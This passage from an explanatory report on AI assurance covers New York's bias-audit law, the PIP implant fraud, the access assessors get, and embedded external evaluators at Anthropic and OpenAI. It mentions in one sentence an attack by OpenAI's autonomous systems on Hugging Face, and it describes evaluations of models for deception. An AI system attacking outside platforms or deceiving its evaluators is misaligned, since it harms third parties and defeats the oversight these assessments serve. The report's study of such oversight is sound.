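None of these studies assigned certificates at random. A factory might apply because it has just hired a manager who takes safety seriously, and that manager might have reduced injuries without the certificate. Together, the studies are still reasonable evidence that management standards can do some good. Their relevance to AI is limited because they measured injuries and emissions, which the companies already had to record. Levine and Toffel did not measure whether the certified companies' products had fewer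 defects, and a defect rate would be the closest equivalent of a blade model's miss rate.

Nobody appears to have published outcome evidence for ISO/IEC 42001, such as a comparison of error rates, incidents or harm at certified and uncertified AI companies. The same is true of assessments under DNV-RP-0671. A salesperson who claims that certified companies perform better should be able to say which standard the evidence concerns and what the researchers measured.

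### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has the longest record of compulsory AI audits. Under its Local Law 144, an employer may not use certain automated hiring tools without a bias audit from the past year, a published summary and notice to applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. DSIT defines a bias audit as an assessment of a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias, but the New York audits are narrower. The auditor reports how often the tool selects or highly scores people of each sex and racial group, and gives impact ratios that compare each group's rate with that of the most successful group.

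Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 complies as fully as one that publishes a ratio of 1. American regulators often use the rule of thumb that a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) suggests a discriminatory effect. An employer with a low ratio might still face a claim under discrimination law, which gives it a reason not to publish.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool's score largely determines the decision, and each employer decides for itself whether it does. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gives the score more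 weight than any other factor would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation.

This discretion also makes the published results hard to interpret. In the reports the students found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been mostly fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

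Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for every audit published up to early November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*. In hundreds of hours, they found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including some for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Some employers had erased earlier results by posting a new audit at the same web address.

Many audits also lacked data on applicants' sex or race. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool advanced 20 of them. If those 20 were all men and the 20 it rejected were all women, the tool actually advanced 70 of 120 men and 45 of 120 women, a ratio of 0.64. This worst case is probably not the real one, but an auditor who leaves out the 40 applicants cannot rule it out. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools'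 impact ratios could fall below four-fifths once they allowed for the missing data.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 possible violations, where the city had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

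Better enforcement could make more employers publish audits, but it would not show whether applicants are better off. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor. Researchers would need hiring results from employers with and without audits, including those that now publish nothing.

### The PIP breast implants

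An assessor can also follow the rules and miss a fraud. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold CE-marked breast implants and for years filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

The notified body, TÜV Rheinland, examined the design documents and audited PIP's quality-management system. It visited the company eight times and announced every visit in advance, so staff had time to hide the industrial gel. It did not test the implants or inspect the company's purchasing records, which might have shown that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

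In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a case brought by a German patient, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the law at the time placed no general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. They had to take further steps only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed the patient's claim, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a separate case. Liability can therefore give assessors a reason to be careful, but an injured person cannot count on an assessor being held liable.

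The EU's 2017 medical devices regulation closed part of the gap by requiring notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples of the product.

A dishonest AI developer could deceive an assessor more easily than PIP did, by giving the assessor one model file and its customers another. The assessor can guard against this by recording a cryptographic hash of the tested file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The wind-farm operator can then calculate the code for its own copy and check that the two match. If the tool runs on the developer's servers, the operator has no file to check, but it could submit photographs of known cracks among its ordinary ones without telling the developer which they are.

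### What the assessor is allowed to see

The New York law also leaves open how an auditor gets access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Most employers rent their hiring software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the vendor's training data or the program's inner workings.

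Different kinds of access reveal different faults. An assessor who can only submit photographs to the blade model can count the cracks it misses. With the training data, the assessor can check whether the same cracks appear in training and testing. With operating logs, the assessor can see whether planners overrule correct alarms. With access to the model itself, the assessor can investigate whether it has learned to recognise the cracks or the stains that often surround them.

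Notified bodies have legal rights to some of this material. Under Annex VII of the EU AI Act, they can obtain the training and test data they need and run their own tests if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. They can examine the model itself only after other reasonable methods have failed. A private assessor has only the rights its contract gives it.

For this reason, contracts are central to a British framework for security services that buy AI from private suppliers. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* proposes a "system card", a standard document in which supplier and customer record evidence about a system's legality, supply chain, performance, security and ethics. The customer adds contract clauses that oblige the supplier to share this information. The framework also covers who is accountable for the decision to buy and which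 checks continue after deployment. The Institute acknowledges that suppliers may be reluctant to disclose everything relevant and that the customer needs considerable expertise to judge what it receives.

#### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Developers of the most powerful AI models have recently begun letting outside evaluators into their offices. Previously, outsiders mainly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some dangers. Its example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from wider access, but its point about timing is sound.

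In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls within them.

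In METR's first large assessment under such access, between August and October, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) that they held about fifteen interviews and accepted no payment, although Anthropic let them use its models free of charge. They estimated that the models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

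METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for the most important part of the argument. METR's agreement with Anthropic did at least let it disclose the removals. After an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could report in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted.

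METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the models in question posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This public disagreement gives readers more reason to believe that METR is independent, though it does not prove that METR is right.

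#### Narrower access at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first participants. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not employee-like.

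Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. It receives no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends, and OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for further access. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report, and Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

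Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). According to an Apollo statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

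Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Informal conversations matter because an employee can raise a problem that the assessor did not know to ask about. OpenAI replied that assessors can request interviews with more employees, that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

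Nobody yet knows whether embedded evaluators make models safer, because the arrangements are only months old and no comparison exists. Evaluators also need competence as well as access. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

A wind-farm operator can ask its assessor for the kind of record that Transluce has promised, without needing to place six people in the developer's office. If the record shows that the developer refused to reveal the ages of the blades in its test photographs, the operator knows which test to demand before paying.
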